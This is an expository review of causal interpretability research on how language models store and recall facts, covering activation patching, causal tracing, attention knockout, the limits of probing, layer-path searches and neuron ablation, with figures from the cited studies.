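# Causal Interpretability Experiments on Memory Mechanisms in Language Models

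## Memory in a language model and what an intervention tests

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. It draws on information in the prompt and in its weights, which are numbers that are adjusted during training and fixed afterward. Causal interpretability experiments on memory study how a model stores, retrieves and uses this information. Researchers change one thing (an internal value, a weight, the prompt or the training data), hold the rest constant as far as possible, and measure the effect on the output.

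Much of this work uses short factual prompts, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". The prompt doesn't contain the city's name, so a model that completes it with "Seattle" must get the name from its parameters. The prompt is also short enough for researchers to follow every step of the computation.

### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of similar layers. The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, used a prompt that splits into nine tokens: The, Space, Need, le, is, in, the, city, of. The probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 on the intact prompt and fell to 0.001 when the researchers added random noise to the first four tokens, which name the subject.

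Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of numbers. That vector then passes through the layers, of which there are 28 in GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, and 48 in the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion. The running vector at each position is the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice:

*vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output*

Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the final vector is the sum of the components' contributions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that one can therefore split the final score for a word into a separate contribution from each component.

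Attention heads produce the first of the two additions. They are the only components that move information between positions. At the position of "of", a head takes a weighted average of the vectors of all tokens up to that point, transforms it and adds the result to the vector at "of". Some of the head's parameters determine where it attends, and others determine what it passes on.

The MLP layer produces the second addition, and it works on one position at a time. Its first matrix compares the incoming vector with many patterns, and its second matrix adds a specific vector for each pattern that matched. The values between the two matrices are called neurons. Many researchers treat the layer as a key-value memory, where each pattern is a key and the vector it adds is the value. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes newer refinements, such as extra gates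 in the MLP layers and a different way of marking word order, but the outline above still holds for current models.

After the last layer, the model uses only the vector at the final token to predict the next word. One more matrix turns this vector into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2 and GPT-J), and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Any information that favors "Seattle" must have reached the vector at "of" by then. The subject's name ends five tokens earlier, at "le", so attention heads must have carried information from there to "of".

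### Two memories, and three stages in using them

The word "Seattle" isn't in the prompt, so it must have come from the weights. This is parametric memory, the information a model holds in its weights as a result of training. If the prompt instead begins with "Engineers have moved the Space Needle to Paris" and the model answers "Paris", it has used contextual memory, which is information available only because it is in the current prompt. The weights still contain the procedure for finding and copying the right word, but they don't contain the claim about Paris. If the prompt mentioned Seattle, the answer wouldn't show which memory the model had used, because both would give "Seattle".

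Either kind of memory can be divided into storage, retrieval and readout. Storage is where the information is held before the model uses it, which is in the weights for a learned fact and in the vectors at earlier tokens for a fact in the prompt. Retrieval is the computation that fetches the information in response to a prompt. Readout is the final step, in which the fetched information raises the score of one word over others. Researchers can easily run an experiment on one of these and report a conclusion about another.

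In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) stopped GPT-2's final token from attending to the subject tokens across a band of nine layers. When the band lay in the middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the correct answer dropped by up to 60%. This doesn't show that those layers store the fact, because the intervention only cut a connection. The probability would drop just as much if the vector at "le" already contained the city but that information couldn't reach the final token.

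To study the earlier stage, the same team set the output of some layers to zero at the last subject token, then measured what share of the 50 words ranked highest by the vector there were related to the subject. Removing ten consecutive early MLP layers cut that share by about 88%, whereas removing attention over a similar range of layers cut it by less than 30%. This shows which components build up the information about the subject, but not, on its own, whether any of that information reaches the answer.

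From these experiments, Geva and colleagues propose that early MLP layers gather many attributes at the last subject token, that information about the relation ("is in the city of") passes to the final token, and that attention heads in the upper layers then extract the one attribute that completes the prompt. But attention heads may store facts as well as move them, because in about 30% of the cases in GPT-2 where attention extracted the answer, the weights of some attention head themselves linked the subject to that answer.

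Hase and colleagues found a similar gap. Knowing which layers carried a fact during processing barely helped in choosing which layer's weights to edit to change that fact. They concluded that experiments that locate a fact and experiments that edit it test different things.

### Why decoding a fact does not show that the model uses it

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes for a particular input. Before interventions became common, probing was the main way to study what networks represent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates probing's most productive period to 2016–2019.

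To build a probe for this example, a researcher would run the model on many sentences about landmarks, save the vector at the last token of each landmark's name, and train the classifier to predict the city from that vector. If the classifier succeeds on landmarks that were not in its training data, the result is evidence that the vector contains enough information to work out the city, but not that any later part of the model uses that information.

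Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, give two reasons why a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. A vector may contain that information by coincidence, without the model using it. And because the probe is also trained, it's hard to separate what it learned from what the model learned. For example, a probe might infer Seattle from traces of "World's Fair" and "Pacific Northwest", while the model arrives at Seattle another way.

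Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the features that align with a probe to the features that affect the model's output. The probe predicts whether Gemma-2-9B-Instruct will answer "True" or "False" to a factual statement when the prompt tells it to answer wrongly. They broke the probe's direction into features using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly the model's True/False score responded to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists.

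The researchers then removed features and counted how often the answer flipped. Removing features that were on both lists flipped 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading more than removing the shared ones did. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the statements and tested on the other, the gap in flipped answers between shared and probe-only features narrowed. The rates were 12.2% for shared features, 8.5% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random ones. The experiment covered only one model and one task, so the exact rates shouldn't be given much weight, but the ordering was the same in every check the researchers ran.

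*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from some positions, although replacing them no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, replacing certain positions changed the prediction even though probes could decode little from them. A weak probe result therefore doesn't prove that a component has no effect on the prediction.

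An intervention tests whether a model uses information by changing that information and watching the output. Suppose a researcher edits the vector at "le" to remove the information that identifies the city. If the probability of "Seattle" stays near 0.92, the model's answer didn't depend on that information at that point. If the probability drops sharply, and a comparable change elsewhere doesn't cause a similar drop, the answer did depend on it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this as judging what a model represents by use instead of by information.

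A failed intervention can also be hard to interpret. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) studies models that write out their reasoning before answering, and whose final answer a probe can read early. In one exploratory test, exchanging activations strongly changed which answer the model mentioned next, but it changed the eventual answer in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no intervention. The paper does not conclude that the model had made no early decision, because the probe may have covered only part of the relevant activity.

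### Where the method comes from

The formal idea is causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses the example of a drug that gives some patients a headache, for which they take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. The drug then has a direct effect and an indirect one that runs through the aspirin. Averaged over patients, and writing Y for the outcome, Pearl's definitions come to this:

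- total effect = Y(drug) − Y(no drug)
- natural direct effect = Y(drug, with the aspirin each patient takes without the drug) − Y(no drug)
- natural indirect effect = Y(no drug, with the aspirin each patient would take on the drug) − Y(no drug)

In the last line, the patient doesn't get the drug but takes as much aspirin as he would have with it. Measuring this directly would require observing the same person both treated and untreated, which is rarely possible.

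A researcher can run the same prompt through a neural network as often as needed, save an activation from one run and insert it into another. Vig and colleagues used this technique to bring mediation analysis to language models, where they studied gender bias. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" was about 0.14. When "man" replaced "nurse", the ratio was about 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or roughly 93.

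To measure the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and gave one component the value it takes when the prompt contains "man". The component corresponds to the aspirin. In a related test on sentences with ambiguous pronouns, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small had the same effect as changing all of them. Meng, Bau and colleagues later adapted the approach to facts in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They damaged the subject of a prompt and restored single activations to see which brought the answer back, a procedure they named causal tracing.

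Ablation, the removal of a component's contribution, resembles the older lesion studies of neuroscience, in which researchers infer what a brain region does from what a patient or animal can no longer do after that region is damaged. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus of Henry Molaison, a patient with epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories of events, but he kept many from earlier in his life. The hippocampus was evidently necessary for forming such memories, but it can't have been the only place that held them. Researchers who ablate parts of a language model also need to distinguish what is necessary for forming memories from where they are held, though they can undo the damage and repeat the test.

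### What counts as evidence

Four terms recur in these experiments, and the Space Needle prompt can illustrate each:

- **Necessity:** a component is necessary if the behavior fails without it. *Example: with the early MLP layers set to zero at "le", the model no longer answers "Seattle".*
- **Sufficiency:** a component is sufficient if supplying it alone brings the behavior about. *Example: the subject is scrambled, but restoring the original vector at "le" brings "Seattle" back.*
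- **Counterfactual prompt:** a version of the prompt that differs in the one respect under study. *Example: "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", which keeps the relation and changes the subject.*
- **Matched control:** an intervention of the same size and place that lacks the property under test. *Example: removing a random direction from the vector at "le" instead of the direction that identifies the city.*

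A component can be sufficient for an answer without being necessary for it. If two components each supply the city, removing either one may change nothing, so neither looks necessary even though the model uses both. Sufficiency always depends on which parts of the model the experimenter left running. A restored vector at "le" produces an answer only because the later layers process it.

An intervention needs a matched control because almost any large enough change to an activation will hurt a model's predictions. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) finds the directions from which a classifier can read a property, removes them, and measures the damage to the model's main task. It then removes the same number of random directions for comparison. The result counts as evidence that the model uses the property only if the random removal does less damage.

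Comparing an intervention with random removal is a demanding test. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that random removal did more damage than the original method in two of three cases. More precise removal methods eliminated this problem. One random draw isn't enough for this comparison, because *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) found that results from random directions vary widely.

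### Four things an experimenter can change

Interventions on **activations** are suited to questions about retrieval and readout. The researcher changes an activation while the model processes a prompt to test which position and layer carry the city's name and which attention heads move it. The change lasts for one run and does not alter the weights, so it provides only indirect evidence about storage.

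Changing the weights tests storage more directly, because the change persists across prompts. After their tracing experiments, Meng and colleagues rewrote part of one MLP layer to give a subject a new attribute. To count as a change to a stored fact, such an edit should carry over to other wordings and leave facts about other subjects unchanged. Even an edit that meets both conditions shows only that these weights can produce the new answer, not that they held the old one.

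Changing the **prompt** is the natural way to compare contextual with parametric memory. An experimenter can state that the Space Needle is in Paris and see whether the model answers from the prompt or from what it learned in training, or add text between the statement and the question. This takes little compute and works on commercial models whose internals outsiders can't inspect. It can show that a model relied on the prompt, but it can't show which components were responsible without a further intervention.

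The remaining option is to change the **training data**, which suits questions about how information gets into the weights, such as how often a fact must appear or whether the model needs to see it in several wordings. A crude version is to compare a trained model with an untrained one. In Vig and colleagues' set of sentences about professions, the average total effect was about 112 in the small GPT-2 and 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the effect comes from training rather than the architecture. This comparison doesn't show which training examples were responsible. To find that out, the experimenter has to control the examples and train the model on them, which is expensive, so most such experiments use small models or short additional training of larger ones.

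## Restoring activations to trace the recall of facts

Activation patching tests whether a particular activation carries the information a model uses to produce an answer. The researcher changes the prompt to remove that information, restores one activation from the run on the original prompt, and measures how far this recovers the original answer. The usual account of how transformers recall facts is based on this technique and on attention knockout, which blocks a connection instead of restoring an activation.

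### Three runs and a recovery score

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate the procedure with two landmarks. It takes three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it processes "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records the output.
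3. In the patched run, it processes "The Colosseum is in" again, but the researcher replaces one activation with its saved value from the clean run. The rest of the computation continues from there as usual.

The output measure is often the logit difference, here the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". To compare prompts, researchers express the effect of the patch as a share of what the corruption took away:

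*recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)*

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The corruption lowered the difference by 5 and the patch restored 3 of that, so the recovery is (2 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.6. A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, 1 means it fully restored the clean logit difference, and a negative value means it lowered the difference further.

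The researcher repeats the third run for every activation of interest. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so a nine-token prompt requires 432 patched runs for the residual stream alone, one for each token at each layer. These runs produce a map of scores by layer and position.

If the information passes through several vectors in turn, restoring any one of them may bring back the whole answer. The scores of different activations therefore needn't add up to 1, and a recovery of 0.6 doesn't mean that the activation holds 60% of the fact. The vector at the final token after the last layer always scores 1 because the model predicts from that vector alone, so its score doesn't show where the fact came from.

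### Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL

This work on facts began when Meng and colleagues applied causal tracing to GPT-2 XL, using about 1,000 factual statements. They corrupted each prompt by adding random noise to the input embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise had three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings. This lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average.

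Restoring a single residual-stream vector recovered much of this loss at two sites. One was the prompt's final token in the last layers, which is unsurprising for the reason just given. The other was the subject's last token in the middle layers, where the average effect peaked at 8.7 points in layer 15, nearly half of the loss. This early site was a new finding, because the model has not yet processed the rest of the prompt at that position.

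A residual-stream vector contains the contributions of all the layers below it, so Meng and colleagues also restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention separately. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP layers and 1.6 for attention. At the final token, attention had a larger effect than the MLP layers.

The researchers also tested what the MLP layers do with a restored vector. They put the clean vector back at the last subject token but froze the MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. Vectors restored in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those restored in higher layers kept most of it. So a clean vector from a low layer helps only if the MLP layers above it can process it, and that processing is largely complete by the higher layers. Freezing attention in the same way did not produce this difference between lower and higher layers.

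From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle MLP layer takes in a representation of the subject and adds remembered properties to it, and that attention in high layers copies the summed information to the final token. They also conjectured that any middle layer could store a given fact equally well. Tracing alone can't test this conjecture because it is about storage.

### How the method shapes the map

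The sharp peak at the early site is partly a result of the researchers' method. Zhang and Nanda traced factual recall in GPT-2 XL again, using 145 pairs of prompts, and varied the corruption, the output measure and the number of layers restored at once.

With noise, the effect of the MLP layers had a clear peak around layer 16. When the subject was instead swapped for another of the same kind, as in the Colosseum example, the peak was barely visible. Across different settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

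Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise damages the model's workings as well as hiding the subject, because such vectors did not occur in training. Their evidence comes from GPT-2 small, tested on prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the correct answer is "Mary". Some attention heads at the end of the prompt copy whichever name they attend to, and on intact prompts they gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" made these heads attend to "John" in the same way. Adding noise to the second "John" instead split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the earlier heads that control where these heads attend recovered the entire logit difference after the replacement (a recovery of 1.04), but only half of it after noise (0.49).

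Swapping in a counterfactual subject is also a narrower test than adding noise. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous buildings in European capitals, so the corrupted run keeps what they share, and patching can only reveal activations that differ between them. This, rather than damage caused by noise, may explain part of the gap between the two methods. Noise also doesn't always exaggerate the peak. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, the swap gave the sharper one. Zhang and Nanda recommend the swap whenever a suitable replacement with the same number of tokens exists, but they don't claim that results from noise are illusory.

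The share of the effect that falls on the last subject token depends on the output measure. With swapped subjects, the total effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times that at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference, so the middle tokens had the larger effect on logit difference.

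Measuring probability may also miss components that work against the correct answer. If the corruption has already pushed the answer's probability down to 0.03, such a component can lower it by at most another 0.03. In the task about names, a head that works against the correct name was visible in the logit difference but not in the probability. The logit difference also cancels out the effect of components that raise all candidate answers equally, such as one that favors every city name over other words.

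The last choice is how many layers to restore together. Meng and colleagues restored windows of adjacent layers for their MLP and attention results because restoring one layer has little effect. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring the same layers one at a time and adding up the effects. When they corrupted the input with noise and measured probability, restoring the layers together gave a peak 1.40 times as high for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Several layers may do something together that none can do alone, or a window may keep corrupted information out. Either way, the peak reflects the effect of the whole window. Restoring single layers gave only a weak peak, at layer 15.

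The evidence therefore supports a broader and weaker early site than the original map showed. How strongly it favors the last subject token depends on the measure, and there is only weak evidence for singling out any one layer.

### Blocking attention, and the three stages of recall

Patching shows which activations can restore an answer, but not when the information moves from the subject to the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues tested the timing with attention knockout. Each attention head gives every earlier token a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Setting a score to minus infinity makes that token's weight exactly 0, so the head can't use information from it. This method leaves the input intact and doesn't require a second prompt.

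The experiments used windows of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, and tested each model on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. Cutting the final token off from the subject lowered the probability of the answer when done in the middle-to-upper layers. Cutting it off from the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35–45%. This effect occurred in earlier layers than the subject's, whether the prompt named the relation before or after the subject.

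Geva and colleagues then took the output of each attention layer at the final token and converted it into scores for words, as the model does after its last layer. For 68.2% of prompts, the top word in at least one layer was the model's eventual answer. This rate fell to 30.2% when they blocked the subject tokens and to 31.5% when they blocked the other tokens. For the MLP layers at the final token, the rate was 31.3% without any blocking.

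These results support the three-stage account of recall, in which the model enriches the subject's vector, passes the relation to the final token and then extracts the answer. By the upper layers, close to half of the 50 highest-ranked words in the subject's vector relate to the subject. When attention extracts the answer, that answer ranks first in the attention layer's output but only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the attention heads do more than copy the vector's most prominent word.

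Extraction also depends on the enrichment. When the researchers gave the upper attention layers the subject's vectors from early layers, before most attributes had been added, the extraction success rate fell by up to half.

The account is incomplete, since for almost a third of prompts no attention layer ranked the answer first. The conversion into words is also only approximate, especially in early layers. Knockout can miss information that reaches the final token before the blocked layers or passes through a token in between, which is why Geva and colleagues blocked several layers at a time. Missing this information would make a connection look less important than it is, so the drops they observed still count as evidence.

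### Which layers does a single fact need?

In the three-stage account, early layers enrich the subject's vector, but the account does not specify how many of them a given fact requires. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched for the smallest set of layers that must process the subject before the model can answer. They tested LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), each on 2,000 prompts that it answered correctly with a single token. In their example, the model completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German".

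The first operation, *lock*, finds where the set can end. It takes the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after some layer and feeds them to every later layer at those positions, so that later layers can't update them. The endpoint is the earliest layer at which the model still answers "German" with the vectors locked. On average, this was layer 4.61 in LLaMA and 7.97 in Qwen, although for some facts it was layer 15 or even 20.

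The second operation, *isolate*, tests a candidate set of layers, such as 4 and 8. Layer 4 receives Merkel's initial vectors directly, and layer 8 receives the output of layer 4. The skipped layers still run, but at the subject's positions they receive vectors from the prompt "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", so later tokens get only information about Gates from those layers. If the model still answers "German" and not "English", the skipped layers weren't needed.

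Trying every combination of layers would take too long, so Hochman and colleagues used a greedy search. It starts from the initial vectors and repeatedly makes the longest jump that keeps the answer correct, never going back. In the Merkel example, the endpoint is layer 9. The first jump goes to layer 4, which preserves "German", because a jump to layer 5 produces "English". From layer 4, the longest jump that works goes to layer 8. The search stops when it reaches the endpoint, or sooner if locking the current vectors already gives the answer.

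To look for a second route to the same fact, the researchers ran the search again and let it use layers up to the top of the model. The averages for both searches were:

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| First path: last layer | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| First path: number of steps, counting the initial vectors | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| First paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
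| Second path: last layer | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Second path: number of steps, counting the initial vectors | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Second path: layers skipped | 6.46 | 10.4 |

To retrieve a fact, the subject usually has to pass through several layers, and for about four facts in five, a different set of layers also works. The claim that these paths are non-contiguous holds better for Qwen than for LLaMA, where two thirds of the first paths run through consecutive layers and the average path skips only 0.7 layers.

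Hochman and colleagues also tested whether the vector at the end of a path is enough to produce the right answer. They supplied it to all later layers and filled all earlier ones with vectors about the other person. The model answered correctly for 55.5% of first paths in LLaMA and 44% in Qwen. In the remaining cases, later tokens must also have used information from the subject's vectors at intermediate layers. When they overwrote the subject's vectors from the end of the path onward, the model failed to answer correctly in over 99% of first paths. The final vector is thus almost always necessary but often insufficient, which fits poorly with a strict division into an enrichment stage and a later extraction stage.

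The greedy search can't guarantee the shortest path, because it never tries a shorter first jump that might allow a much longer second one. A path is "minimal" here if every layer in it is needed, though a smaller set may exist. The search also returns at most two paths per fact, so it gives only a lower bound on the number of paths. Joining the start of one path to the end of the other produced at least one more working path for 35.4% of prompts in LLaMA and 32.8% in Qwen.

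The vectors about Bill Gates might distort the result, since the model has to override them. In a control, the researchers instead gave the skipped layers the most recent vectors from the path. The number of steps hardly changed (5.88 instead of 5.91 for first paths in LLaMA), but second paths ended later, at layer 17.73 instead of 13.93 in LLaMA and 20.87 instead of 18.06 in Qwen. The amount of processing a fact needs therefore seems fairly stable, while where the second path ends depends partly on the intervention.

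Finding a second path that works also doesn't show that the model ever uses it. Hochman and colleagues leave open whether these deeper layers contribute in an ordinary run or are left over from training, and models can compensate for damage in ways that don't appear when they are intact. The test is also lenient, because it counts a path as sufficient whenever the correct word ranks first, however small the margin.

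### The traced layer shifts with the wording

If tracing showed where a fact is stored, rephrasing the prompt shouldn't change the location much. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) present a visual tool for tracing and editing facts, and use it to trace a few facts in GPT-2 XL under several wordings. For the Eiffel Tower and Paris, the strongest effect was at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". For the Space Needle, the strongest effect was at layer 18 with one wording and layer 14 with two others.

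In two of the Space Needle prompts, "Seattle" was already among the ten highest-ranked words at layer 2 or 3. Both prompts ended in "downtown", and the effect disappeared when "downtown" was placed before the subject. "Seattle" probably appeared early because of a simple association with "downtown", not because the model had recalled a fact about the tower.

Benz and colleagues chose these cases by hand and offer them as a reason for a proper study, not as an estimate of how often the layer changes. The traces tended to fall in the same region of the model, but a shift of eight layers within that region is large for anyone who wants to pick one layer to edit. The shift is consistent with the weak single-layer effects that Zhang and Nanda found.

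### Does the early site appear in other models?

Most of the original evidence comes from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which are small by current standards. Later studies have looked for the early MLP site in other text model families, in models that accept speech, and in architectures that process text differently.

The role of the MLP layers varies even among ordinary text models. In GPT-2 XL, they contribute more to recall at the last subject token than the attention layers do. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Qwen, the early attention layers contribute more at that token than the MLP layers. Blocking the output of these attention layers confirmed that they play a part in recall.

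Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found a milder version of this in Qwen2.5-7B, where early attention contributed but the MLP layers remained the main site. The two results differ on which component matters more, possibly because the models and methods differ.

Park and Jo mainly asked whether the site exists in masked diffusion models. These models start with blank positions for the answer and fill them in over several steps, and every token can attend to tokens both before and after it. They compared two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, with ordinary models of matching size and depth. Like Meng and colleagues, they added noise to the subject and restored windows of layers. All four models had an early MLP site at the last subject token and a late attention site where the answer appears. In the diffusion models, the early peak was weaker and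 more spread out, even for facts on which both models in a pair were equally confident.

In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) traced factual recall in LLaDA-8B by replacing the subject with blanks, a corruption used in the model's training. Restoring windows of ten layers produced two MLP peaks at the subject, at layers 0–8 and 18–25. But when they restored one layer at a time, only attention in layer 0 had a sizable effect, with a recovery of about 0.23, and no MLP layer exceeded roughly 0.03. They conclude that the late peak comes from many small effects adding up rather than from a second retrieval site.

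Restoring the whole early block, layers 0–8, recovered 0.936 of the answer's probability. Restoring MLP layers 1–8 recovered 0.781 without the attention in layer 0 and 0.943 with it. So the early MLP layers account for most of the recovery as a group, although each appears negligible alone.

To find out what the attention in layer 0 contributes, Guo and colleagues let the subject's tokens attend to only one part of the input at a time. Attention to the words of the relation kept 84% of the layer's effect, whereas attention among the subject's own tokens kept 21%. Information about the relation thus reaches the subject's tokens in the first layer, before the MLP layers look up the fact. In an ordinary model, a subject can't attend to a relation that comes after it, which is why the two are combined at the final token in the three-stage account. The early site in a diffusion model may therefore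 hold the answer to a particular question about the subject instead of a general collection of its attributes.

*Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (Modica, Landin and colleagues, 2026) traced factual recall in SpiritLM, which builds on the text model Llama 2 and accepts both text and audio. With text input, the effects of restoring activations were nearly identical to those in Llama 2, with strong effects at the subject. With the same prompts as synthetic speech, the effects were far weaker and more diffuse, though some remained around the subject in both MLP layers and attention.

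This could mean that the model uses its text-based recall less when a question is spoken, but the effect is also harder to measure in speech. An automatic transcription of the synthetic speech had a word error rate of 19%, and the researchers had to estimate which stretch of audio contained the subject. A spoken name also spans many short audio tokens, so restoring one of them may have a smaller effect than restoring a written token. Modica and colleagues don't claim to have separated these explanations.

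The evidence for mixture-of-experts models covers only the late site. These models replace the single MLP layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) added noise to the subject but restored outputs only at the final token, so they didn't test for an early site. They did test how finely an effect can be localized within a layer, using 128 facts to choose the layer and the expert and 128 others to measure the effects.

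In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per token, restoring the whole expert layer at layer 44 raised the logit difference by 0.90. Restoring one expert's contribution raised it by 0.46, 0.40 more than the average for other active experts in that layer. Patching in the same expert's contribution from a different fact had no such benefit (−0.03), so the effect depended on the fact. But the patch never made the correct answer the model's top choice.

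In Mixtral-8x7B, which uses two of eight experts per token, restoring layer 19 raised the logit difference by 0.46, but the selected expert did worse than the other active one. Together, the two outperformed random pairs of experts by an average of 0.30, so the effect comes from the pair, not either expert alone.

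## Switching neurons and learned features off and on

Restoring activations narrows the recall of a fact to a range of layers, but each MLP layer contains thousands of neurons. Researchers change individual units to find out whether recall depends on a few of them or many. A unit is either a neuron or a feature learned by a sparse autoencoder or similar network.

### Five ways to change a unit

A neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's current value. Suppose a neuron has the value 4 when the model reads "Barack Obama", 1 on average over ordinary text, and 0.5 when the model reads another politician's name. If v is the neuron's fixed vector, the common interventions have these effects:

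| Intervention | New value | Change in the neuron's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −4v |
| Mean ablation (average value) | 1 | −3v |
| Resampling ablation (value from another prompt) | 0.5 | −3.5v |
| Negative scaling, here by −3 | −12 | −16v |
| Injection of the Obama value into the other politician's prompt | 4 | +3.5v |

Zero ablation is the simplest method, but zero isn't always a neutral value. If a neuron is usually near 1, the later layers were trained with that contribution present, and zero ablation removes it. Mean ablation keeps the usual contribution but can produce a value that never occurs. For example, a neuron that is 0 on half of all inputs and 10 on the other half has a mean of 5. Resampling uses a value the neuron takes on another prompt, but the result depends on which prompt is used, so a stable estimate takes many prompts. Researchers face the same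 choices when they ablate attention heads, such as induction heads.

In the example, negative scaling changes the neuron's contribution four times as much as zero ablation does, because it replaces 4v with −12v. Suppose that other neurons contribute another 6v, which is enough for the model to recognize Obama. Zero ablation leaves those 6v in place, so recall survives and the neuron isn't necessary. Negative scaling leaves 6v − 12v = −6v, so recall fails. This failure shows that later layers respond to the direction v, but not that recall depends on this neuron. Researchers still use negative scaling because removing a unit may have no visible effect when other units do the same job.

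### What an MLP neuron responds to and what it adds

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, worked out the key-value view of the MLP layer. In their notation, an incoming vector x produces

*mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)*

*output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …*

Here kᵢ is the key of neuron i, vᵢ is the vector it adds, and mᵢ is the neuron's value, as defined in the table above. In the model studied, the function f turns negative results into zero.

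Their model had 16 layers with 4,096 neurons each. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most strongly. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as ending in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers, they were more often topics, such as television shows.

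The team converted the vector that each neuron adds into scores for words, then checked whether the top-scoring word matched the next word after the passage that activated the neuron most. The match rate was near zero in layers 1–10 and rose to 3.5% in the upper layers, compared with a chance rate of 0.0004%. So some neurons link a pattern to the word that follows it, but this test found no such link for most neurons.

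All of this evidence is correlational, since the researchers didn't change any neuron, but it suggests that neurons that determine an answer by themselves should be rare. A typical passage activated 10% to 50% of a layer's neurons, which is hundreds at a time. In at least 68% of cases, the top word of the layer's combined output differed from the top word of every individual neuron.

### Knowledge neurons

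Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, nevertheless proposed that a handful of neurons express a given fact. They studied BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in blanks, with prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They gave each of the 3,072 neurons in a layer an attribution score:

*score = w × ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα*

Here w is the neuron's normal value, P is the probability of the correct answer as a function of the neuron's value, and P′ is the slope of P. The integral adds up the changes in probability as the neuron's value rises from zero to w. For a single neuron, it equals P(w) − P(0), the drop in probability that zero ablation would cause. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps.

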